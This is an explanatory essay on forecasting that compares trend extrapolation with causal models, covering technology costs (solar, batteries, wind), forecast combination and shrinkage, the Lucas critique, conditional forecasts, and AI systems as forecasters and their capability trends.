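Adding variables made the forecasts worse. One formula combined Wright's law with Moore's law and fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another added annual production to cumulative production and was less accurate than Wright's law at long horizons. Nagy and colleagues attribute both problems to overfitting, which results from estimating extra parameters from short records.

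### How large an error to expect

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far off a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift, meaning a steady rate of change plus a random shock each year:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − μ + shock

The shocks have a standard deviation of K and their effects last, so the forecast starts from the latest cost rather than from a line fitted through all past costs. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes.

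Two things go wrong over the next h years. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²h to the variance of the error. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of K²/m, and applying it for h years multiplies that variance by h². Together:

error variance = K²(h + h²/m)

Farmer and Lafond estimated K = 0.15 for solar modules. With m = 10 years of data and a forecast h = 10 years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10) = 0.45, so the standard deviation is 0.67. Because y is a logarithm, that corresponds to a factor of e^0.67, or about 2. If a cost of 100 has been falling with μ = 0.10, the central forecast for ten years ahead is 37, with a one-standard-deviation range of 19 to 72 and a 7% chance that the cost will be above 100.

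The table gives the typical error as a factor, for K = 0.15.

| Years ahead | With 10 years of data | With 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 2.38 |

More data hardly improves forecasts one year ahead, but it improves them a lot 20 years ahead, where two-thirds of the variance in the first column comes from error in the estimated trend.

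Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, making about 6,400 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks persist, so a good year often follows another. Allowing for this raises the typical ten-year error in the example from a factor of 2.0 to about 2.4. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of this correction to match the observed errors, so the close fit afterwards is weaker evidence for the corrected formula than it looks.

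The test was also easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave out. Way and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of most technologies has stayed roughly constant, so a no-change forecast is better for those.

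Fast-improving technologies are also harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 + 0.76μ. A technology with μ = 0.5 would have a K of about 0.4 and, by the simple formula, a typical ten-year error of a factor of six.

### Solar power and the energy models

Governments planning for climate change rely on integrated assessment models, which are large structural models that simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together and calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The table converts the yearly rates into a cost for 2020, with the 2010 cost set at 100.

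| | Fall per year | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 2,905 projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Rate that none of them reached | 6% | 54 |
| Past trend for solar modules | 10% | 35 |
| What happened | 15% | 20 |

The trend line was too cautious, but all 2,905 projections were worse. The comparison slightly favors the trend line, because module costs had fallen faster than the other costs of a solar system. Even the most optimistic solar projections from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, were well above actual costs.

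Many of the models included the trend in the form of Wright's law, but modellers had also added floor costs, below which solar could never fall, and limits on how fast anyone could build it. A model that chooses the cheapest option needs some limit of this kind, or it will switch the whole world to solar as soon as solar becomes cheapest. But nobody had good evidence for the particular limits used, and actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors. The limits also reinforced each other, because a model that allowed little solar construction also projected little cost reduction from learning, which kept solar expensive, so the model built little of it.

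Modellers say these results are projections, not forecasts, although governments need some basis for planning. The models also did better on mature fuels such as coal and gas. The *Clean technology cost projections* dataset, published in 2025, cites studies that find many projections are still too pessimistic about solar and batteries.

Way and colleagues tested Wright's law using the solar, wind and battery capacity that people later built, much as Meese and Rogoff tested exchange-rate models using the later values of money and income. The test therefore shows that the law can predict costs from known output, but not that anyone could have forecast the output. A forecast of 2020 solar costs that other researchers published in 2010 is stronger evidence. It used Wright's law and was far more accurate than any projection the agency or the modelling teams made at the time.

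The choice of method changes the policy advice. Way and colleagues, using Wright's law without cost floors, estimate about an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels quickly would cost less than keeping them, even before counting climate damage.

### Expert panels

Expert estimates are another way to use causal knowledge. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) compared past expert estimates and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend forecasts were closer overall, and their ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Experts gave narrower ranges, including in their estimates for 2030.

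Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector. If so, the six results share a cause and are not independent tests.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

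Experts compare more favourably with trend extrapolation in wind power. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) checked their 2015 expert survey against actual costs. The cost of onshore wind power fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, a bigger drop than in the low-cost scenario, which the typical expert had given only a 10% chance of being beaten. But extrapolating the past learning curve would have done no better, because costs fell two to four times as fast per doubling of capacity as they had before.

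For offshore wind, the experts clearly beat the trend. Some studies showed costs rising between 2000 and 2014, so extending the trend would probably have forecast further increases. The experts predicted a fall, and costs fell by 28% to 49% in five years. They correctly expected larger turbines to bring costs down, but turbines grew faster than they expected. By 2019, typical turbines had already reached almost half the growth the experts expected by 2030. Wiser and colleagues conclude that experts are no less accurate than other methods for wind. They ran the survey themselves, and it covers only one technology over five years, but the offshore result is a good example of experts predicting a change in direction, which a trend line can't do.

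### Solar and batteries since 2022

The long fall in the cost of solar power stalled in 2024 and 2025, after Way and colleagues had published their forecasts. The cost of electricity from new solar plants rose by 0.6% in 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025). PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports a further rise in 2025, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour. If the cost had kept falling by 10% a year, it would have dropped by 19% over those two years, so the actual cost in 2025 was about 1.27 times what a trend forecast made at the end of 2023 would have given.

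A miss of that size is ordinary, since the formula gives a typical two-year error of a factor of 1.24 with K = 0.15 and 33 years of data. The cost of building solar plants also kept falling, by more than 10% in 2024, but their electricity didn't get cheaper, because financing costs, the sunniness of the sites and the mix of countries changed.

Battery prices broke their trend more visibly. An annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF found that lithium-ion battery packs cost $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from $111 in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026*, 2026). The price was still 92% below its 2010 level after inflation, which implies a fall of about 16% a year up to 2025. Extending that trend would have given a 2026 forecast of about $94, much further off than a no-change forecast of $111.

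Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that BloombergNEF blames the price rise on trade disruption and a surge in demand for grid storage batteries. Prices rose 23% for storage batteries and 2% for electric vehicle batteries, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The only other annual rise since 2010 came in 2022, when lithium was expensive, and prices resumed their fall the next year. BloombergNEF expects them to fall again in 2027. As with inflation in 2021, the forecast depends on whether the cause of the rise will last, which a trend line cannot show.

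### How often progress jumps

A trend forecast also fails when a technology improves abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measured how common such jumps are, expressing the size of each in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. A new machine that reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

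AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one clear jump equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events caused all of these jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858 and nuclear weapons in 1945. On average, a trend had about a 1% chance of such a jump per decade.

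The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 1% is probably too high for an ordinary technology. But nine of the ten events happened between 1858 and 1987, so an average that includes earlier centuries may understate the modern rate. The size of some jumps also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for accelerating growth.

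Knowing the mechanism would have helped forecast some of these jumps. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. For the speed of carrying a military load, that was a jump equal to about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The jump was foreseeable from the range of aircraft but not from the Atlantic record alone.

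A change in the rate of progress can make forecasts wrong for longer than a single jump can. Airspeed records rose by about 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. A forecaster who expects such changes should estimate the trend from recent years only, though this increases estimation error. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with more past data, up to 16 years, which suggests that lasting changes in rate were too rare in their data to justify using only recent years.

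### Why nobody can date the bend

New products usually spread along an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then saturation. The standard version is the logistic curve:

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the year the curve reaches half its ceiling. While Q is small compared with L, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). A forecaster can therefore estimate k and the product L × e^(−kt₀) from early data, but not L and t₀ separately. A ceiling ten times as high with a later midpoint fits just as well.

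The table shows this for k = 0.4, which means early growth of 49% a year. The first curve reaches its midpoint in year 20 and the second almost six years later.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.80 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 15 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 25 | 88 | 425 | 739 |
| 30 | 98 | 845 | 5,460 |

In year 15 the first curve is only 12% below the exponential, and its growth rate has slowed from 0.40 to 0.35. Shocks of 0.15 a year would easily hide these differences. Ten years later the exponential forecast is more than eight times too high.

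In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) simulated curves with known ceilings and found that standard methods usually put the ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30% of the curve was visible. People who fit S-curves to young technologies will therefore tend to forecast the slowdown too early, as many energy forecasters have done with solar.

Wagenvoort then pooled 120 histories, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, to learn their typical shape. This adds information missing from the record of a single young technology, but the forecasts remain wide. For solar energy in 2050, the 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a factor of 36. The middle forecast, 80 petawatt-hours, is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes now.

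### What knowledge of causes adds

Some limits on a trend are known in advance. A product cannot reach more than 100% of households, and a standard silicon solar cell cannot turn more than about 29% of sunlight into electricity. Since commercial panels already convert more than 20%, better efficiency alone can cut the cost per watt by less than a third. But that limit applies only to efficiency, and cheaper factories and thinner materials can still lower the cost. Similarly, the clock speeds of computer chips stopped rising in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. An engineer who understood heat could have predicted that clock speeds would stop rising, but would have been wrong to conclude the same about transistor counts.

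Mining companies keep getting better at extraction, but they use up the easiest deposits first, and Way and colleagues point out that the two effects have roughly cancelled for more than a century. After inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890. Knowing that a product is mined rather than manufactured is therefore enough reason to prefer a forecast without a trend. Gambhir (2021) warns that material shortages could also stop manufactured technologies from getting cheaper as they have in the past.

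Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when funding changes. Suppose that a technology has a learning rate of 20% and its cumulative output has been growing by 30% a year, so its cost has been falling by about 8% a year. If investment then falls sharply and growth slows to 5%, Moore's law forecasts that the cost will fall from 100 to 43 over the next ten years, while Wright's law forecasts a fall to only 85. Past data can't show which is right, because output rarely shrank in Nagy and colleagues' database, and Way and colleagues mention some evidence that progress continues after a market is saturated. Anyone who extends a trend driven by rising budgets, such as the one in AI benchmarks, is therefore also assuming that budgets will keep rising.

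When a technology has no cost record to extend, researchers have to choose both a learning rate and a structure for the learning. *The structure of technological learning* shows that for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, the same learning rate gives materially different forecasts depending on whether learning is shared across regions, designs and components or happens separately in each. As a simple illustration, five doublings at a 20% learning rate lower a cost of 100 to 33 if every part of the machine gets cheaper, but only to 66 if the parts that get cheaper make up half the initial cost.

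Experts can help here if they are asked suitable questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts judge how complex a design is and how much it has to be customized for each site, rather than what it will cost. Researchers then assign the design the learning rates of past technologies with similar answers. When the method's designers checked it against the history of onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. But they checked only three technologies, whose costs were already known, and a wide enough range would overlap with almost any cost.

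## Combining forecasts, and questions that need a causal model

Averaging the forecasts of a trend line and a detailed model often gives a smaller error than either alone, even when one of them is clearly worse. But averaging helps only with ordinary forecasts. Predicting the effect of a new tax or law requires a causal model, because a naive baseline gives the same number whatever the government decides.

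### How a worse forecast helps

Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The first, a simple rule, has an error variance of 1.0, and the second, a structural model, has one of 1.5. Their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.3. If the rule gets weight w and the model gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

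With equal weights, the combination's error variance is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.184, or about 0.81. That is 19% lower than the rule's, even though the model's own error variance is 50% higher than the rule's. The two forecasts' errors often differ in sign or size, so they partly cancel.

The economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weight for a pair of forecasts in 1969:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

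In the example, w is 0.64 and the error variance falls to 0.77. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula for w reduces to inverse-variance weighting, which election forecasters can use to combine polls and economic conditions. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for the weights on any number of forecasts, w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and 1 is a column of ones.

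The gain depends heavily on the correlation. The table keeps the variances at 1.0 and 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance, equal weights | Best weight on the rule | Error variance, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.96 |

When the correlation between the model's errors and the rule's is above 0.61, the equal-weight average is worse than the rule alone. At about 0.82 the model's best weight is zero, and beyond that it is negative, which few forecasters would trust. A model is therefore worth adding if it makes different mistakes from the baseline, which is what Benter's α measured in horse racing.

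In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) used 1,610 questions from a prediction market to test a forecasting system built on AI language models. The system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

### Why estimated weights lose

Forecasters have to estimate the variances and the correlation from past errors. The estimated "optimal" weights often do worse than a plain average, a result Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle.

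The usual explanation is estimation error. Fitting the one weight in the example adds roughly V/n to the error variance, where V is the variance with the best weights (0.77) and n is the number of past forecasts. Equal weights are slightly wrong, which adds 0.035. The two increases are equal at about 22 past forecasts. That is not many, but the forecasts in the example are unusually different from each other. With variances of 1.0 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.8, estimated weights need about 158 past forecasts to match equal weights, or 40 years of quarterly data.

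Professional forecasters look more like the second case. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) studied forecasts of US output since 1980 from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Only one of 1,229 pairs of forecasters had negatively correlated errors, and most correlations were strongly positive. The forecasters' error variances were also similar. Elliott then took 9,015 groups of three forecasters, estimated the best weights on the first two-thirds of each group's record and tested them on the rest. The plain average beat the estimated weights in more than half of the groups, often by a wide margin. Some groups shared only 15 forecasts, which left ten for estimating the weights and put the estimated weights at a disadvantage.

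Smith and Wallis (2009) reached the same explanation with simulations in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, and support the common advice to ignore the correlations when estimating weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews research finding that an estimated weight can be further from the true optimum than an equal weight.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle less to the weights, arguing that sampling variability in the underlying models can easily swamp the difference between two sets of weights unless those sets are very far apart. Either way, a forecaster gains little from elaborate weighting. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), even a pretrained network designed to find the best mix of two statistical methods beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

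Equal weights work badly when some of the forecasts are poor. The platform Metaculus holds tournaments in which automated forecasters, or bots, compete with ten professional human forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, pools of the best two to ten bots performed similarly, but pools of 30 or more were clearly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer tournament, a pool of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy, and a pool of all 274 scored −12.08.

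A forecaster can screen the models before combining them. One method Wang and colleagues describe drops every model that loses to a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, then drops pairs whose errors are highly correlated. But a structural break can turn a useless model into the best one, so a screen based on a calm period may remove the model the forecaster will need next.

### Pulling a model towards the baseline

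Combining a model with a baseline amounts to moving the model's forecast part of the way back:

forecast = baseline + λ × (model − baseline)

Suppose an exchange-rate model predicts a 10% rise and the baseline is no change. If actual movements have averaged a fifth of what the model predicted, λ is 0.2 and the adjusted forecast is a 2% rise. This approach, called shrinkage, requires estimating only one number, and it reduces the error when a model's forecast is mistakenly extreme. An estimated λ near zero suggests that the model adds nothing to the baseline.

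Shrinkage works badly when the past was calmer than the future. A λ estimated in calm years will be small, because most of the movements the model predicted in those years were noise, and it will shrink the forecast too much when the model correctly predicts a recession.

Some forecasts need the opposite treatment. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, and might give 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. Averaging probabilities from several forecasters can have a similar effect, since the average of forecasts that are each well calibrated may be too cautious. The remedy is to push the probability away from 50% by raising the odds to a power a greater than 1:

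p′/(1 − p′) = (p/(1 − p))ᵃ

With a = 2, a 60% forecast becomes 69% and a 90% forecast becomes 98.8%. If the event forecast at 90% doesn't happen, the adjustment almost doubles the log-score penalty, from 2.3 to 4.4. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots adjust their probabilities after forecasting and also cap them at a minimum and a maximum, which limits such losses.

### Resetting a model after a miss

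Adding only part of the model's latest error in an intercept correction often works better than adding all or none of it. In the earlier example, where the long-run average jumps from 2 to 6 and the noise variance is 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Share of the last error added | In quiet times | After the jump, until the model is re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 17 |
| Half | 1.25 | 5.25 |
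| All | 2 | 2 |

Adding half the error to the forecast removes most of the loss in accuracy after the jump, and adds a quarter as much noise as correcting for the full error. Weather services do something similar in data assimilation, where the size of the correction depends on how reliable the model and the instruments are.

A reset assumes that whatever caused the miss will continue. Resetting the Federal Reserve's inflation projections would have improved the one for 2022 and worsened the one for 2023. In December 2021 policymakers had just underestimated that year's inflation by 3.5 points. Adding the miss to their 2.6% projection for 2022 would have given 6.1%, close to the actual 5.6%. A year later they had underestimated 2022 inflation by 3.0 points, and adding that miss to their 3.1% projection for 2023 would again have given 6.1%, far above the actual 2.8%.

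### Replacing fixed inputs with distributions

Many structural models need inputs that nobody knows, such as next year's oil price or the number of contacts people will have. A modeller can draw each input from a range of plausible values, run the model hundreds of times and report the spread of results. This also corrects the central forecast when the model is nonlinear. For example, an epidemic might have 100 cases this week, an infectious period of five days and a reproduction number that is equally likely to be 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. If few people become immune in the meantime, weekly cases four weeks later will be 57, 306 or 1,644. Their average is 669, more than twice the 306 that the model gives for the average reproduction number, 1.2.

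The main danger is that a range can look wide and still be too narrow. Modellers often draw inputs independently when they actually move together. If a cost has four parts, each with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of 2 when the parts vary independently and 4 when they rise and fall together. Varying the inputs also can't correct wrong equations. The 2,905 projections of solar costs used many different assumptions and were all too high, partly because many of the models set similar minimum costs.

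### The Lucas critique

All these methods assume that the future will work like the past, but a government may be considering a change that would break the pattern. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why forecasts can fail if they extend the past relationship between policy and outcomes. That relationship depends partly on what people expect, and people change their expectations when policy changes.

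Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While the central bank aims for 2% inflation, people expect 2%, and in years when inflation happens to reach 4%, unemployment is 4%. An economist who sees only this pattern might advise the government to hold inflation at 4% permanently. But people would soon expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation would close, and unemployment would return to 5% while inflation stayed at 4%. The old correlation would have remained useful for forecasting if nobody had tried to exploit it.

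The Lucas critique shows that economic relationships may shift when policy changes, but not by how much. A quarter-point change in interest rates resembles dozens of earlier ones, so past data may be a good guide to its effects. Past data are a weaker guide to a policy that nobody has tried, and even a DSGE model can mislead there if its assumptions about how people make choices are wrong.

### A condition is not always a cause

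A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated event occurs, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of what the event would cause. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may simply stay bad.

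A made-up example shows how large the confusion can be. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election, and the Democrats win 80% of the time if it is bad and 20% if it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of staying bad, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy after the election is then 60% if the Democrats win and 30% if the Republicans win, even though the winner has no effect on the economy.

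To find the election's effect on the economy, a forecaster has to compare the two election results from the same starting conditions. If the economy was bad before the election, the chance is 70% under either result. A proper comparison requires listing everything that affects both the election and the economy, and that list is already a causal model.

### Justifying a model that forecasts badly

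A model can forecast badly because its inputs were unpredictable and still be right about how the system responds to them. Hansen's 1988 climate projection, for example, was wrong mainly about emissions, so the model remained useful for asking what lower emissions would do. But anyone could defend a bad model by blaming its inputs, so the case for using a model has to rest on evidence that it predicts the response correctly.

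Past interventions are the most direct evidence. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened in the 1970s, the official forecast was that 15% of commuters would use it. The economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed how commuters chose between cars and buses, estimated how much time and cost mattered to them, and predicted 6.3%. The actual share was 6.2%. The close match was partly luck, but no baseline could have helped, because the railway had no past ridership to extrapolate from.

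The other main source of causal evidence is natural experiments, in which a policy changes in one place but not in a similar place nearby. Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in neighbouring areas under different COVID-19 orders and found that people mostly stayed at home by choice. An epidemic model that attributed the whole fall in visits to the orders would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of lifting them. However, such comparisons measure one policy at one scale, and a national change may have effects that a local one doesn't.

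A model that passes these tests can supply the effect of a policy while a baseline supplies the level:

forecast with the policy = baseline + (model with the policy − model without it)

If a baseline puts inflation at 3%, and the model predicts 4.0% without a rise in interest rates and 3.4% with one, subtracting the model's 0.6-point difference from the baseline gives a forecast of 2.4% with the rise. Any error that raises both model predictions equally cancels out. The method fails if the effect depends on the level of inflation, for example if a rise in interest rates lowers inflation more when inflation is high.

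### AI systems as forecasters

Language models that search the news now forecast about as well as skilled people on standard questions, such as whether a company will file for a share sale by a given date. The strongest comparison is with superforecasters, people chosen for their records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI (p = 0.41 for the difference), was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions drawn from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

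Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, from people working largely alone. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, because an older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

The Metaculus tournaments largely answer the first objection, since people and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. The ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Wilson puts the p-value of the summer difference at 0.935. Copying the market price matters less to someone who only wants an accurate number, but combining a copied price with the market price can't make the forecast more accurate.

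Naive baselines probably account for part of this success. Metaculus instructs its own bots to identify the outcome if nothing changes and give it extra weight. Robert de Neufville (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks the systems' main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. He adds that decision-makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it.

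Those are conditional questions, and researchers have tested AI systems on them much less. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them in about late 2025, the systems of the time did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute expected results from a new benchmark within months.

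Companies already offer such forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes forecasting both branches together to keep them consistent. For instance, the overall chance of a recession has to lie between the chance if a bill passes and the chance if it fails. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody can directly check the predicted difference between the branches because only one of them happens.

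Rare events are harder still. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median human expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) combines estimates from four AI models, and the combined estimate of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed faster AI progress than it expected. No track record can yet show whether either increase is about right.

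Researchers can test causal forecasts in a world they can replay. According to Alexander, the institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the results differ. This measures the decision's effect directly, which no prediction market can do. But the game's rules stay fixed, so a good score would be weak evidence that an AI system can forecast the effects of a policy that changes how people behave.

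## AI capabilities: trend lines against models of compute and research

Forecasters of AI capabilities, like forecasters of solar costs, can either extend a trend or model its causes, which for AI are mainly computing power, better algorithms and the researchers who find them. The useful trends cover only a few years and the best-known causal models date from 2020 or later, but there is now enough evidence to score both methods. Most forecasts of either kind have been too cautious, and most of the error usually comes from one or two numbers.

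### Two measures of ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, collects software and research tasks, measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and then has AI models attempt them. For each model it fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted value h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With h = 5 hours and β = 0.6, a model completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is only about 30 minutes, so a reported horizon needs to include the success rate.

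METR (2026) explained in a January note on the measure's limits that a five-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work alone, and that the model may finish much sooner.

The research institute Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An index point has no everyday meaning. The score has risen roughly in a straight line for long stretches, while the task time horizon has grown exponentially. To extend either trend, a forecaster adds a constant amount per year to the index or to the logarithm of the horizon.

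### Which trend to extend

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, at 320 minutes, a little over five hours. Starting from five hours, the horizon would reach about 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and 40 hours if it doubled every four. METR's data support an even wider range, depending on the start date chosen for the trend.

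| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Forecast one year on, from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 35 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 87 hours |

A trend fitted to a short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it uses fewer models and is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate since 2019 stayed the same.

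On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. She writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Recent progress looked faster, so she chose a higher median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March she thought it implausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if it was still measurable.

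Most of that revision comes from the new starting point. From 12 hours in February, even the slow trend, which doubles every seven months, reaches 32 hours by December, well above her January median. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Starting from the ends of that interval, the same trend gives 14 and 178 hours by December. A trend forecast that starts from the latest value carries forward all the noise in that value, as a no-change forecast does.

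Forecasting a rate between an old trend and a faster one was a common mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

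Todd gives two reasons. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he put many of his numbers about halfway between the two trends. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising in a straight line, but it is more accurate to say that the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor. If a score starts at 5% and its odds triple every six months, it rises to 14%, 32%, 59% and then 81%. A straight line through the first two scores would put the fifth at only 40%.

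Todd did better on the task time horizon at 80% success. Most forecasters expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models got there in April. His forecast of six hours still looked on track in October. The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

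These misses all depend on how fast AI improved in 2025 and 2026, so they are closer to one large surprise than to a dozen independent ones. They show that the recent trend predicted this period better than the long-run trend did, but they are little help in predicting the next change of pace.

### A measure that is wearing out

METR needs tasks that the best models fail, because a model that solves nearly everything could have almost any horizon. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which is why the interval for its horizon was so wide. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's staff have warned against relying too much on such noisy estimates.

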